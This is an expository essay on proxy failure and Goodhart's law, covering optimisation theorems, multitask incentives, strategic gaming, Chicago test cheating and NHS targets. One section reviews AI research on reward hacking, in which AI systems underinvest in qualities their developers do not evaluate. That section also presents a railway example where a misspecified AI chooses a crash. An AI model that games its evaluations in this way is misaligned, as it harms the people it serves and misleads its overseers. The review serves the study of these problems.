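When a school has limited time and money, whatever it spends on raising vocabulary scores has to be taken from something else, and the easiest things to take it from are those the scores don't measure, such as writing and science. With unlimited time and money, the school could raise its scores and leave writing and science as they were, so a proxy that measured only part of the goal would do little damage.

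### A theorem about neglected features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this process in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes a person who gives an AI system an incomplete goal, but the mathematics applies equally to a ministry and its schools.

The model describes the world by a list of features, and the goal rises whenever any of them rises. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, determines which combinations are possible. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and an optimiser moves step by step through the possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

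They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose some omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

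Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that the goal depends on the measured features, so it also applies to proxies that are merely correlated with the goal. If a head teacher cares only about science but maximises vocabulary, science ends up at its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement, the two easiest features to measure. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the others at 6 each, no feature can fall below 0, and the site uses up its spare resources before it cuts anything.

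| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to a proxy value of 10, optimising the proxy also improves the goal. Beyond that, each further gain in revenue and engagement requires a larger loss of diversity and well-being. When revenue and engagement have reached 7 and diversity and well-being have dropped to 1, a small amount of resources would improve the goal seven times as much if it went to diversity and well-being. The optimiser still moves resources the other way, and its last step trades 2 points of diversity and well-being for about 0.14 points of revenue and engagement.

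### Why the theorem does not prove harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". A smaller example from Neth shows how much depends on the starting point. There are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

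Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has x = y = log₂10, or about 3.32, which gives a goal value of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead gives y = 0 and x = log₂19, or about 4.25, so the goal value is also about 4.25.

Maximising the proxy lowers the goal from 6 to 4.25 for a society that starts at (3, 3), but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for one that starts at (2, 2). The second society would have done much better to leave y alone and stop when its resources ran out, with x at 4 and the goal at 6. Giving up both units of y after that adds only 0.25 to x.

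Sometimes neglecting a feature completely is the right policy. Neth gives a case where the goal is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit of y always takes the place of one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises the goal, with y = 5 and x = 0.

To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of the goal, the set of all states that reach that level within the cost limit, including states that violate the lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually exceed the cost limit or fall below the chosen level. Diminishing returns to every feature are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions.

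They proved that Compactness holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. However low a level of the goal we pick, maximising the proxy will push the goal to that level or below if some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −1, the goal would end at 3.29, and even the society that started at (2, 2) would end up worse off. If y could fall to −10, the goal would end at −5.68. However far y fell, x could never rise above 4.32.

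One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail in practice. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the society at (2, 2) gains because y cannot go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough bound as a separate requirement, so the objection shows that the theorem explains less, not that it is mistaken.

The other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any goal whose value has a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The set of feasible states at least as good as 0 now includes every feasible state, even an endless series in which both features keep getting worse. That set is unbounded, so Compactness fails. But going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still lowers the value, from 0.998 to 0.986. Compactness is the right condition for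 unlimited harm, which is impossible if the goal has a lower bound, but most people who worry about a proxy are worried about lesser harms.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach any of these best states when the condition holds.

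Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy is like a deal made by only some of them, and the best deal for everyone would surely give the absent ones something. The analogy is loose, because people have a claim to a share, while a feature matters only for what it adds to the goal. Diminishing returns are a better reason to accept the condition. In the example, raising y from 0 to 1 reduces x by only 0.08 units. Similarly, a school that taught only vocabulary could probably gain from its first hour of writing while losing little vocabulary. Minimal Balance fails when the omitted features are never worth what they displace, as in the case where y is always worth twice as much as x.

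But Minimal Balance shows only that the result falls short of the ideal. The society at (2, 2) satisfies it and still ends up better off. *Actual Balance* compares the result with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3), where no feasible state with y = 0 has a value above 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

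Combined with the theorem, Actual Balance does imply that maximising the proxy ends in harm. But it assumes most of that conclusion, since it amounts to saying that the kind of state where the process ends is worse than the present. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for Actual Balance in each setting. Neth considers a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the papers had no significance at all, no number of them could compensate, and a department that now does some decent research would be worse off. This seems right, but the same judgement is less clear for a school whose pupils currently learn very little, where weeks of drilling for a vocabulary test might displace almost nothing of value.

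Neth appeals more generally to Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there. The idea is that the world is already somewhat balanced, probably for a reason. This is a sensible presumption about institutions that have worked reasonably well, but it gives little support to failing ones.

The theorem describes only the end state, not how long it takes to get there, and the process may not get that far. Parents may complain long before a school abolishes writing, and outside events can keep an omitted feature above its minimum.

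A loss may be worth accepting even when it is certain. In the example, maximising the proxy achieves a value of 4.25, while maximising the goal achieves 6.64. Neth calls the difference, 2.39, the *ideal proxy loss*. If discovering and pursuing the true goal would use up more value than this, the proxy is the better choice. The *actual proxy loss* is measured from the starting point. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2).

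### Paying for one of two tasks

An employer can choose how much of a worker's pay depends on a proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how strong this link should be when the job has several parts. One of their examples was a dispute about paying American teachers according to test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills in the tests.

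A version with two tasks shows when the opponents are right. Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which the test measures, and t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which it does not. The teacher receives a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of t₁. The teacher's personal cost of effort is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is there because teachers get some satisfaction from both kinds of teaching and will do some of each without a bonus. The number k describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that more work on one makes work on the other harder.

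The teacher chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise αt₁ − C. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

α = t₁ + kt₂ − 3

0 = t₂ + kt₁ − 3

With k = ½, the solution is t₁ = 2 + (4/3)α and t₂ = 2 − (2/3)α. Each unit of bonus therefore adds 4/3 of a unit of tested teaching and removes 2/3 of a unit of untested teaching.

Suppose a unit of tested teaching is worth 1 to the school and a unit of untested teaching is worth 2. Without a bonus, the teacher does 2 units of each, worth 6 in total. A bonus of 1 raises tested teaching to 3.33 units and lowers untested teaching to 1.33, so the total is still worth 6. Test results have improved by two-thirds, but the school is no better off, and the burden of the work on the teacher has risen by 0.67.

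Let p₁ be the value of a unit of tested teaching and p₂ the value of a unit of untested teaching. A small increase in the bonus, α, leads the teacher to do more tested teaching. At the margin, each extra unit is worth p₁ but places a burden on the teacher equivalent to α. The teacher also does half a unit less untested teaching, which loses ½p₂ in value and, at the margin, does not reduce the teacher's burden. The gains and losses balance when α = p₁ − ½p₂. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 2, the best bonus is zero.

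Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula also allows for random error in the test, with variance σ², and for a teacher who dislikes risk to a degree r. With the cost function above, it becomes

α = (p₁ − kp₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Economists already knew that a noisy measure calls for a smaller bonus, because noise makes pay depend on luck. The term kp₂ is a separate reason for a smaller bonus, and it remains even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If untested teaching is worth 3, the formula gives a negative bonus, which means the school should pay for lower scores. Teachers can usually lower scores without improving the rest of their teaching, so a fixed salary is the practical answer in such cases.

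The result reverses if k is negative. This may be the case if pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to think, so that work on one task makes the other easier. With k = −½, values of 1 and 2, and no error in the test, the best bonus is 2, higher than if thinking skills did not matter. The two sides of the teachers' dispute could agree about what schools are for and still disagree about bonuses because they disagree about k. Settling the disagreement about k requires evidence on what teachers do when their pay depends on scores.

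In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Any bonus, however small, then draws all the effort to the tested task, and untested teaching falls to its minimum, as it would in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, even if the builder does not mind risk. Like Actual Balance, the assumption of worthlessness makes the state with the unmeasured feature at its minimum worse than having no incentive.

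This could explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. They argue that a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since owners and managers differ in other ways.

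If the tasks can be separated, an employer can offer strong incentives without the distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that the easily measured tasks should go to one worker, who gets a bonus, and the rest to another, who has weaker incentives. A school could split basic skills and higher-order thinking between two teachers. This is harder in a factory, where the same worker can always save time by taking less care.

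### Evaluating AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and its developers evaluate only some of them. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the system will put too little effort into the unevaluated qualities as long as the evaluation has any influence.

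They also define a *distortion index*, the weight that the system in effect gives a quality divided by the weight its developers would want:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

Here w is the weight the developers want, r is the weight in the evaluation (zero for an omitted quality), and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives behaviour. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, the evaluation covers one of them with the right weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With λ = 0.5, the evaluated quality gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%, but total value falls by only about 5%. With λ = 0.9, it gets 99% of the effort and total value falls by 23%. In this model, the evaluation always distorts effort, but the loss isn't always serious. Wang and Huang add that the distortion shrinks if work on an evaluated quality also improves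 an omitted one.

They expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs needs checking, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that developers evaluate will approach zero.

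A single overall score would reward the right division of effort if it gave every quality its correct weight. Wang and Huang argue that such a score does not help, because it compresses many qualities into one number, and this part of their argument is mistaken. The problem comes from omitting qualities or weighting them badly, and a single score can avoid both.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

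Including every feature helps only if the weights are reasonable, though a rough weight can be almost as good as the right one. If the proxy in Neth's example is x + wy and w is below 1/19, the optimiser still ends at y = 0, as if the proxy had left y out. But with w = ½, half the correct weight, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), where the goal is 6.47, just 0.17 below the best possible.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which enough optimisation of a proxy can drive the goal to its worst value, even when the proxy depends on every feature. The results are for goals with both lower and upper limits, so they avoid Neth's objection to Compactness.

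Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that is exactly right about most states of the world and wrong about a few. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. They prove that when no state is perfect, an error about a single state can cause such a catastrophe, however many states there are. This is a worst case, in which the error falls on the worst state and is large enough to put it above all the others. The theorem does not establish how often that would happen.

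*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for a very capable optimiser to pursue it safely. Describing one good outcome is not enough, because that outcome may be unattainable. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs to identify roughly a million good ones.

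Their formula multiplies this number by a factor that grows as good outcomes become rarer. If values run from −1 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and optimising an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01, then the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on such estimates, and on the simplifying assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation and relax it only by treating groups of outcomes as identical.

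The same paper contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy will do better than the starting point if the optimiser pursues it gently enough, provided that options that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in true value. The law guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not that anyone can tell when to stop.

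## What do people do when they are judged by a number?

The optimisers in those theorems improve a proxy score because their designers built them to, whereas a teacher or hospital manager does so because a job, a bonus or a reputation depends on it. The teacher or manager usually has several ways to improve the score.

Suppose a head teacher will lose the job unless the school's average test score rises. The staff can teach better, so pupils learn more and score higher. They can move hours from science to the tested subjects, which may help or harm the pupils overall, as in the multitask model. They can raise the scores without teaching anything, for instance by changing wrong answers on the pupils' answer sheets. They can exclude the weakest pupils from the average by finding reasons for them to miss the test. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell which of these the school did.

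In some cases of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, the regulator has offered the other party nothing. For example, a scholarship committee may use a score that reflects a polished manner as well as knowledge. A coaching company that knows this can put forward its most polished clients, and the committee will pick more of them than if it could observe knowledge directly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of case the closest to Campbell's law.

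In other cases the regulator creates the motive by paying for the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. They call the events "supposed", and the story is doubtful. A similar case from Hanoi in 1902 is better documented. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells it from a 2003 work by Vann.

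French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. The corpses piled up, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, at one cent each, and opened the scheme to the whole population. Residents soon delivered thousands of tails. But live rats without tails appeared around the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers let their rats go. According to John and colleagues, the rat population then surged, but they note that a regular rat census was not feasible, so the size of the surge is uncertain.

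### A model of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out a simple model of how people behave when they are judged by a number. In its example, a school uses the number of books in an applicant's home to decide whom to admit, because children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

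The school moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives each applicant +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected) on the basis of their features x. The applicant can then change x to y at a cost of c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

An applicant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance. A rejected applicant therefore makes a change only if some change would win acceptance at a loss of less than 2, and an applicant who already qualifies does nothing.

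Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family with 81 books buys 19 more for 1.9 and gets in. A family with 80 would have to spend 2, as much as the place is worth, so it doesn't buy any. The effective cut-off has fallen from 100 to 81. A school that expects this can ask for 119 books. Families with 100 to 118 books then buy enough to qualify, and families with 99 or fewer don't. The school admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but many of their parents have bought useless books.

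This correction works only because every family faces the same cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers groups whose costs differ, so that no single cut-off is right for both. If a book costs a rich family only 0.05, because the money matters less to it, that family will buy up to 39. With the cut-off at 119, the school admits rich families that started with 80 books and rejects poorer ones that started with 99.

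Gaming also weakens a linear score that rewards every extra mark. Suppose a mark is the sum of learning, with a standard deviation of 10, and luck, with a standard deviation of 5. Each mark brings a reward of b, and adding a marks by tricks costs a²/(2k), where k is a person's skill at gaming. The best choice is a = bk, so the score becomes

M = G + luck + bk

Let k have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, unrelated to learning or luck.

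| Reward per mark (b) | Average rise in marks | Correlation between marks and learning | Extra learning to expect from one extra mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Learning is the same in every row. If everyone gamed the marks equally, all the marks would rise by the same amount and the correlation would stay at 0.89. The ranking gets worse because people differ in how well or how willingly they game. Doubling the reward quadruples the variance that gaming adds, so a score that works well at low stakes can become a poor guide when the stakes are a few times higher.

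The model leaves out real improvement. Hardt and colleagues judge the school's decisions by what applicants were like before they changed anything, so a child who reads the new books and benefits from them counts the same as one who never opens them. According to *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024), later work has studied how to encourage people to improve their real qualifications.

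The standard model also assumes that people know the rule perfectly and respond in the best possible way. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) questions this assumption and cites evidence from Björkegren and colleagues that people sometimes spend effort on changes in the wrong direction.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret is a reliable defence, since the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from who gets accepted. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who arrive one after another and can each make only certain changes. In earlier models of this kind, applicants usually see the rule and stay as they are if no change would get them accepted. In the 2025 paper, applicants who cannot see the rule still try to improve their chances. In the book example, a family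 with 70 books that wrongly believes 85 is enough will buy 15 and still be rejected, while a family with 125 may buy more to be safe. The number of books then depends partly on each family's guess, which is another source of error.

### High-stakes testing in Chicago

Chicago's public schools are a good place to study how people behave when judged by a number, because the stakes rose sharply at a known time and the city kept detailed records. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It could dismiss or reassign staff at schools that did not improve enough. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also needed minimum scores in reading and maths to move up a grade.

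Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's test scores under the policy with the city's own earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Relative to those cities, Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. But its pupils also took a state test that did not affect promotion or probation. Scores on that test had been rising before the policy and continued to rise, with no comparable jump. After adjusting for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on them.

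Answers to individual questions on the Iowa test suggest where the gains came from. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 on more complex ones such as estimation and word problems. In reading, it rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 on the last fifth, which suggests that pupils were trying harder to the end. These gains had some value, since adding fractions is a useful skill, but they were narrower than the total score implied.

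Teachers also seem to have shifted effort towards maths and reading. Scores in those subjects rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, which had no stakes attached. Science and social studies scores still improved, so teachers do not seem to have neglected those subjects outright.

Schools could also choose which pupils counted, because the official results left out many pupils in special education. In the grades Jacob studied, the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% before the policy to 13.9% afterwards. Cohen (2007) notes in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* that how far a school could escape sanctions this way depended on how its pupils had performed before the policy. The rise in the average score is misleading even if some of the extra pupils benefited from the placement.

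Some teachers and administrators cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago pupils' answers to individual test questions from 1993 to 2000. One sign was a class whose scores jumped one year, then rose little or fell the next. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs were barely related in most classrooms, but large swings in scores were much more common among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, they estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

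The true rate of cheating is probably higher than estimated. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, their method caught fewer than 60% of the simulated cases.

Cheating increased with the stakes. In low-achieving classrooms, the probation and promotion policies each raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. The rate did not rise in classrooms with average or better pupils, where neither policy posed much of a threat. Cheating was also rarer in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests.

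In 2002 Chicago let Jacob and Levitt choose about 120 classrooms for a second test, described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Trained officials gave a different version of the test three or four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table shows each group's gain since the previous year on each test, in points on the test's standard scale. A typical Chicago class had gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths.

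| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

We would expect some decline in any group chosen for its large gains, because of regression to the mean. The classes in the third row give a rough idea of how much, as they lost 3.3 points in maths and nothing in reading. The suspected cheats lost 10.7 points in maths and 16.2 in reading.

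Jacob points out, however, that cheating was too rare to explain more than a very small part of the city's rising scores. Most of the difference between the two tests seems to have come from behaviour that broke no rules, such as teaching what the Iowa test emphasised and getting pupils to concentrate.

### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production planning.

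Reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70% within a year. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) notes that the rest of the UK had the same ambulance target, but only England made it part of a ranking.

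Inspectors found that a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Services also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening. The proportion ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%, so the same percentage of responses within eight minutes could describe very different sets of patients.

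Some A&E departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals met another target, a 12-hour limit on how long emergency patients waited for a bed, by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

In the most serious case, a hospital's eye department met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Hospital records show that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

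Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not work out how much of the reported improvement was real. Patient surveys give a partial check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69%. Care therefore probably did get faster, though it was slower than the official figures implied.

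### Why the waiting-time targets did better

The best evidence in favour of the English targets concerns waiting lists for planned treatment. According to OHE, a British health economics research organisation, the government cut the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the targets. They measured how the proportions of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months changed in each country, and attributed the difference to the English regime. The result varied with the data, but long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures.

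This method removes influences that affected both countries equally, but not the effects of anything else that England alone did at the time. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* attributes the shorter English waits of the 2000s to a combination of measures, including an increased supply of care. The targets may have worked partly because hospitals had more capacity to meet them.

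Propper and colleagues' result resembles Jacob's comparison of Chicago with other cities, in that the measured quantity improved more where it had consequences. The apparent conflict with the Chicago evidence arises because a second test raised doubts there. The nearest equivalents to that test for English hospitals are more encouraging. Patients' own reports of A&E waits improved, and Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, cites good evidence that the four-hour target substantially reduced death rates, but warns that badly designed targets can do harm.

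The main difference is probably what the numbers measured. A shorter wait is part of what patients want. Someone who gets a new hip after six months instead of eighteen is better off, even if the manager acted only out of fear of being fired. A higher test score is mostly valuable as evidence that a pupil has learned something, and it loses that value if the pupil has only practised the test.

But the eye department's target also concerned waiting, and it led to blindness because the department gave new patients earlier appointments by taking them from existing patients who needed them more. A target is safer when people can meet it with additional resources than when they have to take time from unmeasured work.

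Who records the number also matters. Ambulance services supplied their own response times. Chicago schools kept the completed answer sheets until the end of the testing week, and staff were supposed to erase stray pencil marks and darken faint answers. In terms of the model, manipulation under such arrangements takes little effort compared with real improvement.

### Proxy failure without intent

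Gaming can spread to people who were at first unwilling to do it. An honest manager who reports a response time of eight and a half minutes may get a lower star rating than a rival who writes down eight. Bevan and Hood expect some honest managers to learn from this and start gaming too.

Competition can have the same effect without anyone learning or intending anything. Imagine a city's tutoring companies, some of which only drill pupils for the test, and none of which ever changes its methods. Drilled pupils average 60 marks and the others 50. Families choose companies by their results, so each year a company's share of pupils changes in proportion to its average mark. The ratio of drilled to undrilled pupils then grows by a fifth every year. If a tenth of pupils start with a drilling company, about half will attend one after 12 years and about 90% after 24.

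John and colleagues argue that proxy failure is a single phenomenon found in organisations, brains and evolution. In their account, a *regulator*, such as a government or a population of peahens, has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. The agents need not be conscious. The proxy and the goal come under pressure to diverge when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well.

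Their main example from neuroscience is addiction. The brain uses dopamine, a signalling chemical, as a rough proxy for the value of an action. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the neural connections behind whatever the person has just done, which usually helps them repeat useful behaviour. An addictive drug raises dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking it while other activities lose their appeal. In this account, the agents are patterns of neural connections that compete for influence over behaviour, and the proxy fails even though they cannot intend to cheat.

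Peahens choose mates partly by their tails. A splendid tail may indicate a healthy male, but selection can favour ever larger tails even if they stop indicating health. Such pressure does not always lead to failure, because a peacock whose tail grows too large will not survive, and a company that rewards staff for the wrong things for too long will go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect the worst failures in institutions that face few such limits. They also propose that more complex systems are more prone to failure, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

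*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 20 commentaries and a reply. According to the reply, Nonacs objected that a peahen's true goal is to have successful offspring. If other peahens like large tails, a mother who chooses a large-tailed mate will have attractive sons, so the proxy has not failed. Pernu made a similar point about addiction: "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success." Pernu also wanted to drop the language of goals and agents and describe everything as control systems.

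John and colleagues reply that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whose goal one has in mind, and that no single choice of goal is correct. A large tail can help one peacock's family but harm the population, which would be better off if no male had to grow one. They also argue that a control system's target state is simply a goal.

This answers Nonacs but weakens the original claim. If an observer can choose the goal, the same facts can count as a failure or a success, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that proxy failure is universal. The problem is less serious for human institutions, where the goal is often on record. The French officials in Hanoi, for example, wanted fewer rats. The account therefore seems to me best supported where people have stated their aims, and more of an analogy for peacocks.

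Kapeller and colleagues objected that proxies can fail for reasons unrelated to optimisation. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish *open* failure, in which the proxy was poor from the start, from *closed* failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may still help with an open failure but tends to worsen a closed one.

Fernández-Dols went further and blamed the goals. In this view, an abstract aim such as justice is unattainable, and people keep using the proxy because it gives them an illusion of progress. John and colleagues agree that this often happens and that some goals should be abandoned, but they think the proxy should be improved when the goal is worthwhile.

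### Value capture

A manager who falsifies ambulance response times still knows that the ambulances were slower than the record shows. People can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for, a process the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. Someone with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions based on that version. For example, a person might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the daily count, even on days when rest would do them more good. Students can come to care about grades in this way, and researchers about citations.

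Nguyen recognises that such numbers are attractive because they make it clear what to do next and how well one is doing. But institutions design their measures to work for many people at once, so a measure is unlikely to fit any one person's life closely. Someone who adopts the measure as their own aim has less reason to notice when it fits badly.

Ainslie, commenting on John and colleagues, made the related point that a proxy may "turn into a goal in its own right". John and colleagues give the example of money, which people first want for what it buys and may later pursue for itself. They do not think this is always harmful, because the ability to adopt new goals may also let people pursue aims that evolution did not give them. A child who starts reading to earn gold stars, for example, may come to love books.

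Value capture calls for different remedies from gaming. In the strategic model, people stop manipulating a score when the reward disappears. Someone who has made the score a personal aim may carry on, and an auditor will find nothing false in their figures. Researchers cannot tell from test results like Chicago's how common this is, because a teacher who drills fractions out of fear of probation produces the same scores as one who has come to believe the test covers everything important. They would need to see what each teacher did after the stakes were removed.

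## Why are societies hard to explain with one variable?

A teacher who drills pupils for a test is responding to the test, but people also respond to one another. They join a strike because their colleagues have, or read a book because everyone else seems to be reading it. So a single variable can be a poor guide to the result even when nobody is trying to manipulate that variable.

Most quantitative social science nevertheless relies on linear models. In *The use of linear models in quantitative research*, Castro Torres and Akbaritabar (2024) searched the abstracts of articles published between 1990 and 2022. Among social science abstracts that named a statistical method, almost two-thirds named a linear model. Their broad definition includes models that bend the weighted sum into a curve, and the alternatives they counted, such as network analysis, don't predict an outcome. They quote Charles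 Hirschman, who complained in a 1994 discussion of research on birth rates that the standard model in social science is that "society works pretty much like a regression equation."

### Abbott's six assumptions

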